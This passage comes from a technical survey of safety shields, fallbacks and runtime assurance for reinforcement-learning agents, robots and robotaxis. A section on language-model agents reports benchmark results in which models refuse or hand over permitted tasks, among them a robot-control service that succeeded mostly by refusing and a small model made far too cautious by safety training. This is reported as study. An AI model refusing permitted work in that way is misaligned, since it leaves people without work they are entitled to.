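The simplest solution is a central shield, which treats the robots as a single agent with four joint actions. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) built such shields in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Each agent submits its action, and if the combination is unsafe, the shield changes as few actions as possible. A central shield requires instant communication, and each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625. The researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents in their grid worlds.

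Factored shields each guard one area of the map and whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross a border only if one shield allows it to leave and the next allows it to enter. Otherwise the agent stays where it is, so this design needs a default action that is always safe. In two tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented every collision during 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, though the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents can get stuck at the borders, because a shield lacks information about the other side and blocks moves that are in fact safe.

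A decentralised shield needs no communication while the agents run. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a central shield and give each agent i its own set of allowed actions Dᵢ. Every combination of actions from D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ must be safe. For each state, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose one safe joint action, such as A for robot 1 and B for robot 2.
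2. Consider another action for one of the agents, and list all the new combinations it would make possible.
3. Allow the action if all of those combinations are safe. Otherwise, reject it.
4. Repeat until every action of every agent has had its turn.

For the two exits, the algorithm stops with robot 1 allowed only A and robot 2 allowed only B. It could also have started from the opposite pair, but it cannot keep both pairs, because the robots could then choose the same exit. Each agent must also be able to update its own copy of the shield without information about what the others did.

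In the grid worlds tested, this removed few joint actions on average. The central shield allowed 23.3 of the 25, and the decentralised one allowed 22.1. But the lost actions were concentrated where the agents were close together, which is where coordination matters most. Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions, and neither consistently led to more reward.

The experiments also show that even a simple world with two agents is hard to model. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models, "each containing subtle but serious bugs", before they had correct ones. In the later *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis try to learn the shield instead, for cooperating agents that can observe the full state.

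### When the agents see different things

The 2022 method assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can observe which state they are in.

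If agent 1 must always choose A, then agent 2 has to choose A in one state and B in the other, but it cannot distinguish the two states. If agent 2 must always choose A instead, agent 1 can match or oppose it as required. Both rules would be safe if followed, but the agents can follow only the second, so in this case the fixed role has to go to the agent that observes less.

A program has to make such choices for all states together, because one observation can come from many states. Melcer and colleagues do this with a SAT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. No algorithm can solve every shield-construction problem of this kind. Theirs always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure when a shield exists.

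The new shielding method was tested in a dark grid where two agents must move at every step and can see only the neighbouring squares. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other agent within five squares for one step and then has to recharge. Earlier methods failed to produce a shield for this task, but the new one succeeded. Adding a memory of the previous step made the shield much less restrictive, because an agent that has just seen the other one far away can safely move for a while. With a recharge time of five steps on a 6-by-6 grid, this memory raised the average return from −21 to 56. Unshielded agents averaged about 84, but broke the safety rule about five times in 100 episodes.

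The table compares the requirements of each design.

| Shield | Communication while running | What the designer must settle beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every agent submits its action before anyone moves | A joint model | The joint actions multiply with each agent |
| Factored | Agents share a shield with others in their area, and neighbouring shields coordinate | How to divide the map, and a safe default action | Delays at the borders |
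| Decentralised, same observations | None | The allowed actions of each agent in each state | Loses safe combinations that need coordination |
| Decentralised, different observations | None | The allowed actions of each agent for each observation | The program may find no shield |

Newer designs are meant to recover some of the lost combinations. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes several contracts in advance. Each contract gives every agent its own rule, and the rules together imply the safety rule for the whole group. The learner picks the contract that earns the most reward. For the two exits, one contract would be "robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes B", and another the reverse. Either is safe as long as both robots follow the same one.

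### The cost of treating others as adversaries

All these designs assume that the builder controls every agent. The builder of a self-driving car doesn't control the human drivers around it, so the obvious alternative is to treat them as part of the environment and guard against anything they might do.

Treating other agents as opponents can leave no state safe. On a two-lane road, an oncoming car could swerve across the line with less than a second's warning. If the rule is "no collisions" and the other driver is treated as an opponent, even a parked car is in a dead end, because the opponent can drive into it. The backward algorithm would mark every state within the other car's reach as a dead end.

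Builders usually avoid this by narrowing the rule to what their own machine can control. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a state with a pedestrian as unsafe only if the car is within 5 m, has not yet passed the pedestrian and is moving faster than 2 m/s. A car that has slowed to 2 m/s therefore satisfies the rule, even if someone walks into it. This makes safety achievable, but the guarantee doesn't cover every collision. The limit on pedestrian speed is just as important, because the car could never safely exceed 2 m/s if a pedestrian could cross the road instantly.

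Guarding against another agent can hurt performance even when that agent's actions are limited. The researchers also shielded a car approaching a junction while another car drove towards it. Because the shield guarded against the other driver's worst possible action, which often did not happen, it repeatedly braked the car and then released it. The same caution can stop a robot completely in a crowd.

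### Conventions

People solve the two-exits problem on the road without negotiating, because they keep to one side and give way according to known rules. Such a convention removes the combinations of actions that lead to a crash before anyone has to choose. The algorithm for decentralised shields produces a similar convention, which Melcer and colleagues call "right of way". One agent has priority, and the other must accommodate anything the first may do.

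A convention has to give the two robots different instructions, based on something both can observe. If they run the same program and receive the same inputs, they will choose the same exit and crash. If each tosses a coin, they crash half the time. The rule "the robot on the left takes exit A" works if both can tell which of them is on the left.

In the decentralised shields, even an agent with priority may not put the other in a state with no safe action. Similarly, a car with right of way can arrive too fast for the other driver to stop in time, so the right-of-way rule needs a speed limit as well.

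The guarantee then depends on everyone following the convention. That is a reasonable assumption for a fleet of warehouse robots with one owner, who can install the same rules in all of them. On a public road, if one driver in a thousand ignores a give-way sign, a car that relies completely on the sign will meet such a driver about once in a thousand encounters.

A builder can find out how much the car has to rely on other drivers by computing the safe set under several assumptions. The first might let other cars do anything physically possible, the second might add that they stay in their lanes, and the third that they also give way. If the car's normal driving states are in the safe set only under the third assumption, the safety case depends on other drivers giving way, and the builder needs evidence of how often they do. The car should also monitor whether they do. Once another driver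 fails to give way, the shield's guarantee no longer holds, and there may be no safe action left.

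## Choosing a fallback and handling the case where no safe action is left

If another driver ignores a give-way sign, an automated car may have no safe action left, but it still has to do something at the next step. The action it takes is its fallback. The shield also uses the fallback whenever it rejects the agent's choice and has to replace it.

### What makes a fallback valid

Suppose a car brakes fully whenever its shield rejects a command. Braking is a valid fallback only if it meets three conditions.

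**The fallback must work from every state that the shield permits.** Let R be the set of states from which the builder has shown that the fallback keeps the car safe. The shield should allow an action only if every possible next state is in R. Being in the larger safe set W isn't enough, because the car may have to swerve there instead of using the fallback. The fallback must also work despite the fault that triggers it. A car that needs its cameras to find the hard shoulder can't rely on pulling over as its fallback when the cameras fail.

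**The fallback must lead to a state where the system can stay safe.** A car stopped in front of a wall can stay there, but a drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so it must eventually land.

**The fallback must act in time.** At 20 m/s, a car whose brakes deliver 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If the wall is 50 m away, the car covers the spare 10 m in half a second, so detecting the problem, switching controllers and applying the brakes must take less than half a second in total. If they take a full second, the car needs at least 60 m, and R has to exclude any state closer to the wall at this speed.

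### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What the builder must show beforehand | What the machine checks while running |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The stopping distance, and that standing still is safe | The free distance ahead |
| Verified backup controller | The region from which the controller always recovers | Whether the next state is in that region |
| Stored plan | A safe first plan and a correct checker | Every new plan |
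| Learned recovery policy | Test results, since there is usually no proof | A learned estimate of the danger |

A backup controller needs a proof that covers a whole region of states. In a Simplex design, if the estimate of that region is too small, the backup takes over earlier than it has to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces these early takeovers by using several backup controllers, with recovery regions computed in advance for separate ranges of operating conditions. While the robot is running, a program picks the regions that fit the current conditions and can switch to whichever backup recovers faster. On the test robot, this decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. Switching between backups needs its own proof of stability,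 and one standard approach is to require a minimum time between switches.

A builder can avoid proving anything about the backup controller by checking its plans while the machine runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do this in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. A planner, which nobody has verified, extends the command into a plan that is meant to end safely.
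3. A checker simulates the plan. If the results are uncertain, it computes all the states the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan is permanently safe, the checker stores it and the machine carries out its first command. Otherwise, the machine carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

A plan is permanently safe if the machine breaks no rule while following it, or afterwards while repeating its last command for ever.

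Suppose a car is 52 m from a wall at 20 m/s and receives a command every half-second. The agent proposes coasting. The planner adds four seconds of full braking, which stops the simulated car 2 m from the wall, so the checker accepts the plan. Half a second later the car is 42 m away, and the agent proposes coasting again. That would leave 32 m for a stop that takes 40 m, so the checker rejects the new plan and the car begins the braking stored from the previous one.

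Mehmood and colleagues' safety theorem uses the same argument as a predictive filter's guarantee. It requires a safe plan at the start, a correct checker and an accurate model. If the checker runs out of time, the machine follows the stored plan. Jäger and colleagues warn that such checks may miss their deadlines on small embedded processors. As long as the stored command always goes out on time, a missed deadline reduces performance but not safety.

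A checker that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so the researchers prove a second one. The agent keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real planners miss some safe plans, so a builder should measure how often the machine falls back unnecessarily.

In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks on their own steered two aircraft into a collision. With the checker in place, all the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart. The method works less well with wind and other disturbances because a fixed list of commands can't respond to them. The possible positions spread out as the plan gets longer, so the checker has to reject more plans.

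Where both of these approaches are too difficult, builders can train a policy to recover. SAILR, an early method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), still needed someone to supply a backup policy. The backup takes over when the agent's action is riskier than following the backup immediately by more than a set amount. SAILR then records the episode in the agent's training data as ending at that point with a reward of −1, which teaches the agent to avoid interventions.

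Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy, running without the backup, is at most ε riskier than the backup, where ε is how far the learner fell short of the best policy for its training problem. If the backup fails 1% of the time and ε is 0.5%, the final policy fails at most 1.5% of the time. But the builder has to know both the backup's failure rate and ε to calculate this limit.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains the recovery policy itself. ReGuard, a small language model, receives a text description of the scene and estimates the smallest future safety margin after each action. Reachability analysis would compute this margin exactly.

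In a simulated drive among obstacles, ReGuard's recovery policy reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A policy with direct access to the vehicle's true position failed in 13.2%, so ReGuard came fairly close to what was achievable. But its estimates were too optimistic. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail, so a policy like this cannot guarantee safety.

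A good recovery policy can be useless if it starts too late. In the same study, a policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way hardly improved the agent's success rate when used only as a fallback. The monitor that triggered the fallback was trained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash, so it often reacted only after a crash had become unavoidable. ReGuard did better because it jointly learned when to intervene and how to recover.

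### When doing nothing is unsafe

An aircraft can wait by circling. For a group of aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that don't intersect, which gives people time to intervene.

A walking robot has much less time. If it freezes on one leg, it topples like a pole. With its centre of mass at height l and a distance x₀ ahead of its foot, the offset after t seconds is roughly

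x₀ cosh(t√(g/l)),

where g is 9.8 m/s². For a height of 1 m, an offset of 2 cm grows to about 23 cm in one second. The fallback therefore has to be a recovery step that brings the other foot down in the right place. Freezing becomes safe only when the robot is standing steadily on both feet.

A vehicle in traffic can usually stop, but whether stopping is safe depends on its surroundings. Two incidents in San Francisco illustrate this. Neither involved a shielded learner, so they are evidence only about fallbacks.

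On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it wrongly classified the accident as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her. Cruise describes the same manoeuvre and distance in its summary of an outside investigation. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that engineers found the taxi had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and misjudged its own position.

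Pulling over makes sense after a side impact because it clears the lane, but it is dangerous if somebody is under the car. Like the robot at the dark junction, a car that can't rule out either possibility needs an action that is safe in both cases. Here, staying put would have been much safer than moving.

In the second incident, vehicles caused trouble by staying put. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

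According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, three or more of the taxis got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews on calls to two fires. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure what to do. He saw the incident as an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

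Stopping to ask remote staff was a reasonable fallback for one car at a dark traffic signal, but it failed because many cars did it at once and the staff couldn't keep up. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another. A builder should therefore test a fallback with the whole fleet using it at once.

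### Refusal as a fallback for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually fall back on refusal. A guardrail, a program that screens the model's output, blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. This works when somebody asks for instructions to build a bomb, because nothing more can go wrong after the answer is blocked, but it can fail when an agent has already started to act.

In one of Pandya and colleagues' tests, a shopping agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. Refusing to act left the cart over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the models, but a capable model may already be able to recover in familiar situations.

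In the driving test, a guardrail that stopped acting when it found no safe option had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended at that point. The vehicle reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. On a road, a car travelling at 20 m/s would keep moving after its software stopped steering, and could still crash.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both harm and excessive refusal with RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a physical robot arm. The robot should refuse some of them, such as putting a phone in water. Others are acceptable but need care, such as moving a cup past a laptop. Potential harm counts as harm, so carrying the cup over the laptop counts even if nothing spills.

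With no added safeguard, the harm rates of six general-purpose models ranged from 9% (Gemini 4 Argon in simulation) to 77% (Grok 4.7 on the physical arm). The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 runs on a smaller set of simulated tasks, but only 11 of those runs (28.2%) counted as safe successes. It never succeeded at a task that required it to carry on. In nine of the 11 successes the request was harmful, and in the other two an unexpected event made stopping the right response.

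Models can also refuse more in the real world than in simulation. On the physical arm, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed a person a small knife. They rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so a builder who tests only there could miss the difference.

Zhu and colleagues' own safeguard, also called LEASH, is designed to avoid unnecessary refusals. A fast model scores each proposed action for safety. If the score is too low, the planner has to look again and propose something else, and it can end the task if it finds no safe way to continue. The only safety check that can end the task directly is the one on the initial request.

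With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11.2% to zero in 276 runs. Its safe-success rate rose from 79.0% to 80.8%, but the rise came from the tasks with harmful requests, where refusal counts as success. On the other four types of task combined, the safe-success rate fell from 74.6% to 72.0%. Four models also caused no harm on the physical arm, but each had only 13 runs, and a true harm rate of 20% could still produce that result.

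LEASH didn't help Gemini 4 Argon with sudden events either, such as a hand entering the area where the robot was about to put a knife. The model caused harm in 8 of 45 such runs without LEASH and in 9 with it. One likely reason is that LEASH reviews an action before it starts, and during a long movement it checks only for pouring and for the gripper opening.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a model proceed, refuse, ask a question, add safety constraints, recover from a failure or hand over to a person. Recovery is correct only if the failure has done no irreversible harm and the robot has a feasible remedy. The robot must then verify the result before it resumes normal work.

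The models answered questions about scenes from generated videos, so no robot carried out their decisions. The best existing model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave a fully correct answer in 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of longer sequences. When it should have proceeded, it chose something else in 49.2% of single-image cases and 42.1% of longer-sequence cases.

Safety training made one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, far too cautious. Before training, it proceeded in 75% of the sequences where it should have refused, asked, added constraints or called a person, and after training it proceeded in none of them. But when it should have proceeded, it failed to 71.9% of the time, up from 10.5%. Training also led to more handovers in cases where the robot could have recovered on its own. A builder should therefore measure unnecessary handovers as well as harm, especially if one team has to respond to all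 the handovers.

### When the list of safe actions is empty

A valid fallback guarantees at least one safe action only while the model is accurate. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends defining a response for states outside the safe set, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action.

Taking the least risky action gives the agent the best chance of avoiding an accident, but it no longer guarantees any limit on that risk. A shield with a relative threshold always allows this action. An absolute shield has no probabilities to compare, but it can pick the action whose worst result the backward algorithm marked in the latest round. This delays the forced accident for as long as possible, which gives the environment more chances to do something harmless.

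If accidents differ in severity, the fallback should minimise expected harm instead of the probability of an accident. When the car with weak brakes is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, every command leads to a crash, so minimising the probability of a crash gives no reason to brake. Full braking would still halve the impact speed, which cuts the impact energy to a quarter.

A builder can also relax the limit. If the limit is 5% and the available actions have risks of 6%, 7% and 30%, raising it to 8% allows the first two. This leaves the agent some choice but gives up the 5% guarantee. A weaker one may still hold. If at most 1% of flights need the higher limit, and the total remaining risk on those flights is at most 20%, they add at most 0.2 percentage points to the fleet's accident rate. The builder has to set the higher limit in advance, because a program that raises it whenever no action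 qualifies has no limit. A slack variable in a safety filter has the same weakness.

Ranking the constraints determines which rule to give up first. In the water tank, suppose the level is 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for another second. The tank may overflow, and no permitted action can prevent it. If preventing an overflow ranks above protecting the valve, the controller can close the valve early to stop the level rising. Giving up the valve rule resolves all nine of the tank's dead ends. The controller can then guarantee again that the tank neither overflows nor runs dry, though not that valve movements are three seconds apart.

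The builder has to compute a safe set for each shortened list of rules, because an action that obeys the most important rule now may make that rule impossible to obey later. Removing a rule never makes the safe set smaller, so the controller can work down the ranking and keep adding rules until the next one would leave the current state outside the safe set. It guarantees only the rules it keeps.

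Handing control to a person gives up the formal guarantee, unless the builder can prove that every permitted human response is safe. The machine also has to stay safe while it waits for that response. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes an F-16 dive in May 2016 during which an instructor in another aircraft radioed the unconscious student three times to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call.

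Human helpers can also be overwhelmed. Suppose ten remote operators can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. They can handle 15 requests a minute, but if a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that regulators need to set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

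A person who is available may still ignore the machine's advice. Pandya and colleagues tested this with a simulated driver that followed advice only if it sounded urgent. ReGuard's warnings reduced that driver's failure rate from 67.8% to 57.1%, even though the researchers had supplied the correct manoeuvre. With a driver that didn't need advice to sound urgent, the rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%.

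### What to log

An empty list should trigger an alarm, which TempestPy, for example, doesn't give. To find the cause afterwards, a builder needs a record of each step that includes:

- the estimated state, or all the states the machine could be in
- the agent's proposal, the command the machine carried out, and whether it came from the fallback
- the actions that each rule allows separately, and those that all the rules allow together
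- the risk of the safest action, or the value of the barrier function
- the time the shield took, and the versions of the model and limits it used.

A shrinking list of allowed actions or a rising minimum risk can warn of trouble before the list is empty.

The real mistake may be a much earlier action that led into a chain of dead ends. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) suggests finding it by working backwards in a simulator or by asking experts, as investigators do after aviation accidents. If the safe set has been computed, the builder can find the last logged state in the set and examine what happened next.

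| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The first state is already outside the safe set. | A bad start | Check the starting state before every run. |
| An allowed action led from inside the safe set to a state outside it. | A wrong model or a wrong state estimate | Check the sensors, correct the model and recompute the shield. |
| Each rule allows some action, but no action satisfies them all. | Conflicting rules | Compute the safe set for all the rules together, or rank them. |

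A single step out of the safe set proves an error only if the shield is absolute, because under a shield that allows some risk, the step may be due to chance.

When rules conflict, the software has usually combined constraints while running without checking beforehand that they were compatible. If it records the limits from each source, developers can see which one removed the last remaining action.

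Shperberg and colleagues store each catastrophic action they discover, with the state where it occurred, in a shared table that blocks it for all agents. This works only if the states are discrete and someone can identify which action was the real mistake. Blocking an action can leave its state with no safe action, so the builder should rerun the backward algorithm after each addition to the table.

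## Checking that the safe agent can still do its task

A robot 0.6 m wide has to carry a parcel through a doorway 0.9 m wide. Its safety rule requires a clearance of 0.2 m on each side, so it needs an opening of 1.0 m and can't go through without breaking the rule. But it can stop anywhere in the room, so it always has a safe action and could follow the rule indefinitely without delivering the parcel.

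The backward algorithm does not detect this problem because it searches only for states from which the environment can force an accident. Training to convergence doesn't help either, because even the best policy the shield allows stays in the room.

### Testing whether the goal is within reach

If the model is finite, the builder can check before training whether the task is still possible:

1. Compute the safe set W and delete every unsafe action.
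2. Mark every goal state in W.
3. Mark every state in W that has a safe action whose possible results are all marked.
4. Repeat step 3 until it marks nothing new.

In symbols, if G is the set of goal states, then

R₀ = G ∩ W,

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {s in W : some safe action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Rᵢ}.

If the search marks the starting state, the agent can reach the goal safely whatever the environment does. The search has to use only safe actions. Separate checks for safety and for reaching the goal would both pass for the doorway, since the robot can stay safe and can also get through by breaking the clearance rule, but it can't get through safely.

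The task may still be possible when the search leaves the starting state unmarked. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 10% of its attempts to cross a door sill, leaving it where it was. The search leaves the state unmarked because an adversary could make the wheels slip every time, but a real robot that keeps trying will eventually get across. The builder should therefore also compute the highest probability of reaching the goal with safe actions alone. If no path of safe actions leads from the start to the goal, that probability is zero and training will not help. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that computes strategies that are both safe and optimal in models with chance.

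A drawing is enough to check whether the robot can get through the doorway safely. The builder enlarges every obstacle by 0.5 m, which is half the robot's width plus the clearance, and treats the robot as a point. The enlarged door posts overlap by 0.1 m, so there is no safe path from the room to the goal.

The model must include the goal, which safety models often omit. A fixed destination is easy to add because the model already contains that position. If the robot has a list of packages to deliver, the builder can check each leg separately, but the robot could pass every check and still run out of battery over the whole trip.

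If the agent cannot reach the goal, its success rate stays at zero however long it trains, and interventions are often concentrated in one place. The builder then has to change the rule, the machine or the task. The doorway leaves at most 0.15 m on each side, so requiring all of it as clearance would leave no room for steering error. Requiring 0.1 m would let the robot drift 0.05 m either way. Whether 0.1 m is acceptable depends on why the builder originally chose 0.2 m. If half of that was an allowance for poor sensors, better sensors may solve the problem.

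### When the filter brings the robot to a halt

A safety filter can also stop a robot that has a safe route to its goal. Suppose a controller always steers straight for the goal, and a long wall with rounded ends stands in the way. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. There the proposed velocity points straight into the wall, so the nearest safe velocity is zero and the robot stops permanently.

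Control theorists call such a halting point an undesired equilibrium. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show how to find these points for a controller that would reach the goal from everywhere if it had no filter. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, and a filter that weights all directions equally, the robot halts at x exactly when

h(x) = 0 and v(x) = δ∇h(x) for some δ < 0,

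where v is the velocity the controller proposes and ∇h is the direction in which the barrier function h increases fastest. In other words, x lies on the edge of the safe set and the controller is pushing straight at the obstacle.

The halting points stay the same if the designer changes α, which determines how early the filter acts, or describes the same safe set with a different barrier function.

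For a robot moving in a plane with one obstacle of limited size, Mestres and colleagues also count the halting points. Each is normally either stable, meaning the robot returns to it after a small push, or a saddle point, meaning a push in most directions frees the robot. In that case there is always one more saddle point than stable points, so the total is odd and there is at least one halting point.

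- **A round pillar** has one halting point, a saddle. Only a robot heading exactly for the pillar's centre gets stuck, and a slight sideways push sends it round.
- **The long wall** has three, all on the side away from the goal. The middle one is stable and there is a saddle near each end. A robot that arrives between the two saddles slides to the middle, and returns there if something nudges it.

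A different controller may avoid the stable point, but not always. Mestres and colleagues describe an obstacle with an inward curve that has a stable halting point for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal. They also construct a three-dimensional system that circles forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle. A monitor that checks only for zero speed would miss this circling, so it should measure progress towards the goal instead.

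Designers have tried to build the goal into the filter by adding a Lyapunov function, so that the program steers the agent toward the goal as well as keeping it safe. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) showed that this combination can still have stable halting points. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) explains how to choose a parameter of the program to remove these points or confine them to a small area around the goal. According to Mestres and colleagues, earlier combined designs can also stop a robot well inside the safe set, where an ordinary filter never stops it.

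The log of a halted robot shows speed and h both near zero, with the filter overriding the agent's commands to move at every step. If the reachability check found a safe route, the rule isn't the problem. The usual fix is to add a planner that routes the robot around the obstacle, so the filter only has to correct small errors.

### Freezing in a crowd

A robot can also stop when its surroundings are so complex that its planner rates every path forward as unsafe. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this "freezing robot" problem in crowds.

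*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. Many researchers tried to improve these predictions because uncertainty can make a corridor look blocked. If a pedestrian may drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s, then after three seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere in a band 3 m wide, and a few such bands fill a corridor. But a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder blocks the corridor even if the robot predicts each path exactly. These predictions leave out the fact that people make room for someone coming the other way.

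Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and people's paths together. The method starts with a probability distribution over the path of the robot and of each person, then lowers the probability of combinations in which any two come too close. The robot then follows its own path from this joint prediction, which includes people stepping aside.

Trautman tested the method in 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. One reason is that a robot with no acceptable path may make a wild evasive move. One robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The best cooperative version performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre.

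These results come from one hall with cameras mounted overhead. *Frozone* (2020) points out that such early methods did not fully account for practical problems on a real robot, such as losing sensor data as it moves. The remedy also gives up the worst-case guarantee because it relies on people cooperating. A robot that uses it still needs a fallback for people who don't notice it, such as someone looking at a phone.

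Safety filters that plan for the worst case are especially likely to make a robot stop moving. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) simulated a robot and a human meeting head-on. With a planner based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the robot stopped almost immediately and the human had to do most of the work of avoiding a collision. With the paper's own planner, the robot showed early which side it would pass on, and then both the robot and the human moved aside.

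A robot in a crowd slows down long before it freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study that found a threefold loss of performance at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. A builder who counts only complete stops will notice the problem late. Travel times that grow with the size of the crowd are an earlier sign, and they also help to distinguish freezing from a halting point, since a frozen robot moves again when the crowd thins out.

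### Shields that enforce progress

A shield could in principle prevent this waiting by enforcing a liveness property, such as "the robot eventually delivers the parcel". But it would still be hard to tell when the shield should intervene, because the robot may be about to set off by itself.

An easier version of the shield, like those of Carr and colleagues, never forces progress. It only blocks actions that would put the goal out of reach, such as one that would drain a drone's battery halfway to its destination, and relies on the agent to keep trying the remaining actions. If the agent might instead alternate between two routes forever, like the robot with the two aisles, the shield has to force particular actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests deciding when to do this by assigning one penalty to interfering and another to neglecting the goal.

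Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, intervene gradually instead. Their shields enforce any omega-regular property, a broad class of rules about infinite runs that includes safety, liveness and mixtures such as "never hit a wall, and visit the charger again and again". Before the agent runs, a program solves a game on the graph of the model and sorts the important actions into three kinds:

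- **Unsafe actions**, which the agent must never take.
- **Actions to give up eventually**, which it may take only a finite number of times.
- **Groups of progress actions.** If the agent keeps returning to the states where a group is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

The shield gives unsafe actions a probability of zero. It lowers the probability of an action of the second kind each time the agent takes it, and raises the probability of progress actions each time the agent could take one but doesn't. An enforcement parameter γ sets the size of these changes.

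Suppose a robot at a junction turns towards a profitable area with probability 80% and towards its charger with probability 20%. With γ = 0.1, passing the junction ten times without turning to the charger raises the charger's weight from 0.2 to 1.2, while the other weight stays at 0.8. After rescaling, the robot turns to the charger with probability 60%. The shield also removes any action whose rescaled probability is at or below a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the charger is the only choice left after 70 such passes, or after seven with γ = 1. Once the robot turns to the charger, the count of passes resets to zero.

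Anand and colleagues prove that the property holds if the graph is correct and the agent starts in a state from which the property can be satisfied. They also prove that, under further conditions, a small enough γ and threshold keep the agent's reward as close as desired to what it earned without the shield. One such condition, for average reward and a goal the agent must visit repeatedly, is that the agent can reach every state from every other. But a small γ can also mean a long wait, because "eventually" sets no deadline. If the parcel must arrive by noon, the builder should write that deadline into the rule.

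In such a connected world, random choices alone would keep bringing the agent back to the goal, so the shield helps by making the visits more frequent. Anand and colleagues tested this in 383 random grids, where a robot had learned to collect reward and also had to keep visiting a target region. They compared the shield with making the robot's choices more random. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often. Raising γ increased visits and lowered the reward, most steeply when the target was far from the reward. They did not compare the shield with earlier ones, because the closest tools were not accessible.

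They also applied it to a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed it safely but not always on the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent a crash but does not guide the lander to the pad, so they added the pad as a goal. The evidence for this case consists of recordings, which show that the method can work there but not how often.

### Choosing a replacement that helps the task

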